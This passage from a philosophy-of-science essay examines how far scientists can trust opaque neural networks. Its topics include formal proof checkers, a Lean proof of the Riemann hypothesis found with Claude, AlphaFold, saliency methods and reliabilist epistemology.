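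The cap set may belong here too, although Duede and Davey treat it as something a person can easily check. A set of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs, and for each pair, one particular third point must be absent from the set. Unless mathematicians find some structure that shortens the checking, they will probably leave it to a simple program.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Duede and Davey were describing a possibility in 2024. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians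 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A person reading the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at ten seconds a line would need more than five years without a break. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed all his checks and that six checkers accepted the shorter one.

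So people know the proof is correct, and nobody had to explain how Claude found it. It is less clear whether this knowledge is wholly a priori. Burge's entitlement lasts only while people have no reason for doubt, and bugs in proof checkers gave them one in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bugs that year in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof, and in other checkers.

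One response was to run several checkers written by different people. Separate programs are unlikely to share a bug, but that is an empirical reason for trust, much like Tymoczko's. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that, assuming set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. This formal proof replaces part of the empirical reason with a mathematical one, though people must still trust the hardware.

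A checker also cannot determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Duede and Davey do not discuss this problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates it with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathematicians would discover this mistake because they could not prove the statement. They could miss the mistake if the formal statement were true but weaker than intended.

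That risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained the statement, and specialists had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which another company's AI system formalised in 2026, is a harder case because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

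Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis holds is a separate problem. Alpöge himself had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he released the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. Its second draft, dated 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The draft reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Someone who had mastered the guide would understand why the Riemann hypothesis follows from those thirteen statements, but would have to rely on Lean for assurance that they are true.

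At the same ten seconds a line, a person could read the shorter version in about five weeks of eight-hour days, but they could confirm every line and still miss the main ideas. Explaining Claude's inner workings would probably not help much either, since mathematicians want to know why the theorem is true, which requires understanding the proof.

### Checkers outside mathematics

Duede and Davey end by asking how far scientists could gain knowledge outside mathematics by attaching transparent checkers to opaque models, and they leave the question open. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a formal proof contains everything a checker needs, whereas a forecast of where aftershocks will strike has to be checked against outside evidence. When a network proposes a solution to an equation, a transparent program can check the solution by substituting it back into the equation. That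 would answer the first of Frigg and Reiss's two questions, but scientists would still need observations to find out whether the equation describes the world.

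## Skin lesions, materials and proteins, where the prediction is the finding

Often nobody can prove a network's prediction or check it by substitution, and scientists report the prediction itself as their finding. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem in such cases. He makes exceptions for outputs that people can verify independently, and for routine tasks they already understand, such as picking out galaxies in images, where he thinks accuracy often suffices. In his 2022 companion paper on the remaining cases, he assumes that scientists can be justified in trusting a network and asks what could justify that trust.

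### Two networks with the same score

Duede calls trusting a network on its record alone *brute induction*. The record of deep learning in general can't justify this trust, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. Scientists therefore test the particular network on held-out data, but Duede objects that networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use.

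Suppose that cases come in a common kind and a rare kind. With invented numbers, two networks might compare like this:

| | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Score when 1% are rare | Score when 20% are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 96% | 0% | 95.04% | 76.8% |
| Network B | 95% | 99% | 95.04% | 95.8% |

If 1% of the test data are rare cases, the overall score cannot distinguish the two networks. A hospital that sees many rare cases would get far worse results with Network A. Duede adds that in many fields extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set may leave out many kinds of them.

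Scoring the ten rare cases in a test of 1,000 separately would reveal Network A's fault without anyone opening the network, provided the testers knew to separate those cases. But Duede is worried about kinds of case that nobody has thought of. His argument shows that a good score on one mixture of cases is not enough, though it leaves open whether some programme of testing could be.

### Geiger counters and experts

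Scientists have reasons to trust many instruments besides their track record. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas in a strong electric field. That electron knocks others loose, and the cascade produces a charge that the device registers. Under the right conditions, this has to happen. A neural network also runs on a physical machine, but Duede points out that its answer depends on the function it learned. No physical process forces that answer to match what the network is predicting.

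Checking a network's outputs against known cases gives less reason to trust it than checking a mercury thermometer's readings against known temperatures. Mercury expands in a regular way, so tests at a few temperatures are a guide to the temperatures in between. Nobody has similar grounds for assuming that a network behaves regularly between the cases in its test. A network also doesn't qualify as a theoretical instrument, as a simulation does, because people don't know which principles it follows.

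Duede then asks whether people could trust a network as they trust an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and reviewers have checked the proof. The mathematician's reputation is a good reason to believe the theorem only because someone can evaluate the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that networks have reasons too, but nobody can evaluate those reasons, so a network's reputation does not rest on evidence that anyone has examined.

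This comparison may overstate how well experts can explain their judgments. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may be unable to list everything she responded to, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her diagnosis. Still, her colleagues can check the same mole for the features she cites. With a network, they would have to guess what led to its answer from estimates of how that answer would change if the photograph were different.

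### Experiments on the network

Duede proposes a new category of justification for trusting networks, in which researchers observe the network and experiment on it, much as they would study something in nature. He calls these methods "nascent but promising" and does not say which experiments would be enough to justify trust.

This is hard to reconcile with Duede's 2023 paper on discovery, where he writes that outputs treated as findings need a justification "which (as of now) only network transparency can provide". In a footnote, he allows that there could be reasons that don't appeal to the network's logic or rest only on its track record, but he adds that nobody has yet established such an epistemology.

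The two papers disagree about work on protein structure. The companion paper cites it as a success, and says that recent scientific literature provides good evidence that scientists can be justified, not just that they might be one day. The discovery paper gives the same work as an example of findings that opacity prevents scientists from evaluating. Duede finished the papers within a few months of each other, so it seems unlikely that he changed his mind. Perhaps he counts experiments on a network as a step towards transparency. If so, he is asking for much less than full knowledge of the learned rule.

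### Moles and faces

Sullivan compares two networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, and its makers say it outperforms dermatologists. The other predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person of the same sex, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth and predicts that gay people's faces will be less typical of their sex.

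Doctors already know a great deal about how cancerous moles look, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks the first network can help people understand why a mole needs attention, at least on white skin, which made up most of its training data. The second network partly relied on grooming and on the way people pose for dating profiles. Neither has anything to do with hormones, and other evidence also counts against the theory. Since the two networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty accounts for the difference.

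Sullivan's conclusion is plausible as a claim about understanding, but it would not satisfy Duede about reliability. Dermatology shows that photographs of moles contain useful diagnostic information, but not that this network found it. If doctors had tended to place a ruler beside the moles that worried them, a network could score well by detecting rulers, and everything dermatologists know about moles would still be true. Sullivan acknowledges this danger, citing a classifier that used snowy backgrounds to tell wolves from dogs, and she relies on saliency maps to expose such shortcuts. Her argument about moles therefore depends on methods that Duede distrusts.

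Outside knowledge is sometimes enough to show that a model's accurate predictions are misleading. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to critics, Sullivan describes a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, but their risk was low only because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could see from the predictions alone that they were a bad guide to treatment. She would have no such warning for a condition that nobody had studied.

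Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan misdescribes the obstacle to understanding. Jensen calls it "mechanism uncertainty", meaning that people don't know the causes behind the correlations a network has found. Schelling built his checkerboard without evidence from any real city, whereas a network learns from data about its subject. Jensen therefore classes networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without explaining what produces them. Seismologists' laws for how quickly aftershocks die away seem to be of this kind.

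Jensen also thinks that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain. They may disagree less than it seems here, since Sullivan says in her reply that networks only suggest causal hypotheses, which other research must support. But Jensen's term seems to describe the face network better. Its predictions did correlate with sexual orientation in dating photographs, but its makers lacked evidence about the cause.

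### A network said to have learned chemistry

If a network contained an accurate description of its subject, scientists might learn about the subject by examining the network. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) finds no good reason to believe that networks contain such a description. He contrasts fine-grained models, in which most parts stand for something in the world, with highly idealised ones, which distort or omit most of what they are about. The lattice gas, an idealised model, represents a flowing fluid as points on a flat grid. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but someone who took the grid for a picture of a real fluid would draw false conclusions.

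Duede accepts that networks represent their subjects, because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. He doubts that the weights and units in between stand for anything in particular, so he classes networks as highly idealised. The comparison with the lattice gas makes networks look better understood than they are, since physicists know what they left out of the lattice gas but nobody knows this about a network.

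His main test case is a network that predicts formation enthalpy, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. Its makers examined the activity in each layer. The first layer seemed to group elements as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that they assumed, rather than showed, that each layer builds more complex concepts out of simpler ones. He adds that retraining the network, or changing the training data slightly, would alter weights throughout it, so he sees no reason to think that any single unit has a fixed meaning.

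Duede is right that the grouping does not show that the network uses chemical groups to make its predictions. His point about retraining is weaker, because two networks could both use the same information even if they stored it in different places or spread it over many units. Researchers could test whether a network uses the groups by altering its activity for sodium to resemble its activity for potassium, which belongs to the same group, and then checking whether its predictions change as chemistry would suggest. Duede's companion paper seems to call for this kind of experiment.

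### Protein structures nobody has checked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and no one knows a general principle for working out the shape from the chain. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of which researchers had determined by slow and expensive experiments. By 2024 DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold.

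In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2024) observes that most scientists take these structures at face value. A team looking for a drug may design molecules to fit a predicted structure and then test the molecules but not the structure. The prediction is then only a guide in Duede's sense, because the evidence that the drug works comes from the later tests. But a biologist who looks up a protein's shape and reports it treats the same prediction as a finding. Zakharova stresses that the protein-folding problem was always about determining individual structures. She also cites Terwilliger and colleagues, who call the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments.

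She sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

She defends the second claim by comparing AlphaFold to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. Likewise, someone who knows AlphaFold's success rate still doesn't know that a given structure is right. Astronomers, by contrast, know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory that predicts it.

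Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. She suggests that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of protein folding, and that science as a social enterprise can know this principle even if no person does. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who defines scientific knowledge by its role. For Bird, it must consist of propositions, pass through processes that tend to filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research or action.

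Her argument has a gap because she defers the question of whether AlphaFold has found the real principle or only shortcuts that happen to work. If it uses shortcuts, there may be no known principle behind its predictions, even in Bird's social sense, and the predictions would not satisfy her second claim. It would be simpler to weaken that claim and allow knowledge that rests on enough data and good checks. She considers this option but says such support shows only that the outputs are reliable.

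She also assumes that AlphaFold is sufficiently reliable, and gives no error rate. Even if only 1% of the structures were badly wrong, that would be two million structures. An average rate would not tell a biologist how far to trust a prediction for an unusual protein, because the proteins studied experimentally may not be typical of the rest. AlphaFold attaches confidence scores to its predictions, but researchers still need experiments to find out how often its high-confidence predictions are wrong.

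AlphaFold may also count against Duede's claim that networks require a new kind of justification. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that opaque networks raise a special problem for science because researchers have nobody they can trust to understand everything a network has learned. *Of opaque oracles* presents AlphaFold2 as a counterexample and concludes that relying on AI in science poses no new problems for social epistemology.

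### Rare but serious errors

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. They argue that scientists should judge a computation by external signs, such as whether its code passes checks, its results match data, and experts find it sound.

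Zakharova thinks this is not enough for AlphaFold, because nobody can compare a prediction with a structure that nobody knows. That objection seems hasty, since researchers can determine a structure after AlphaFold has predicted it and see whether the two match. Enough of these comparisons would show how far to trust AlphaFold on similar proteins.

Humphreys, who favoured a version of reliabilism himself, raised a more serious difficulty in 2020. He argued that a single error may be bad enough to make people withdraw their trust, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with face recognition in criminal cases. If a system identified 10,000 suspects and got one wrong, it would still be right 99.99% of the time, but the misidentified person might go to prison.

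Durán answers that such errors occur when one of the outside signs of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he discusses when people should suspend, revise or override their judgement of an algorithm. He gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and a formal check of the code would have found the fault.

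Engineers could identify the missing check because they knew what the code was supposed to do. This is harder with a network that calls a husky a wolf, because people first have to suspect that the network is responding to snow. They might find this out by testing it on images with many different backgrounds, without looking inside. But the less they know about what the network responds to, the harder it is to choose the right tests, so a reliabilist may still need some interpretation of the network.

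### What saliency methods miss

Duede finds saliency methods fragile and limited to particular inputs, and objects that researchers lack principles for deciding when to trust them. The methods' results can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the paper on representation, Duede imagines a map that highlights an eagle's beak and eyes. The network may seem to recognise eagles by these features, but units that stay inactive may matter just as much.

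A local measure can mislead. Suppose a network's output equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. When x is 3, a small change in x makes no difference to the output, so a gradient-based method gives x a score of zero. Yet setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0, so an experiment that makes a large change can reveal that the output depends on x.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do experiments of this sort on trained networks. They look for parts that do particular jobs, then alter or disable those parts to see whether the output changes as expected. This answers some of Duede's criticism, because a wrong interpretation can fail the test. But it can take a lot of work, and explaining one part does not show when scientists can rely on the whole network.

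Full transparency would still not justify a causal claim. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms fit the same observations. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are therefore not enough to show that scientists have found the real mechanism. Suppose two genes are always active together in the patients studied. One network predicts a disease from the first gene, and another predicts it equally well from the second. Someone who understood both networks perfectly would know which gene each one uses, but a laboratory would have to switch off one gene and leave the other active to find out which causes the disease.
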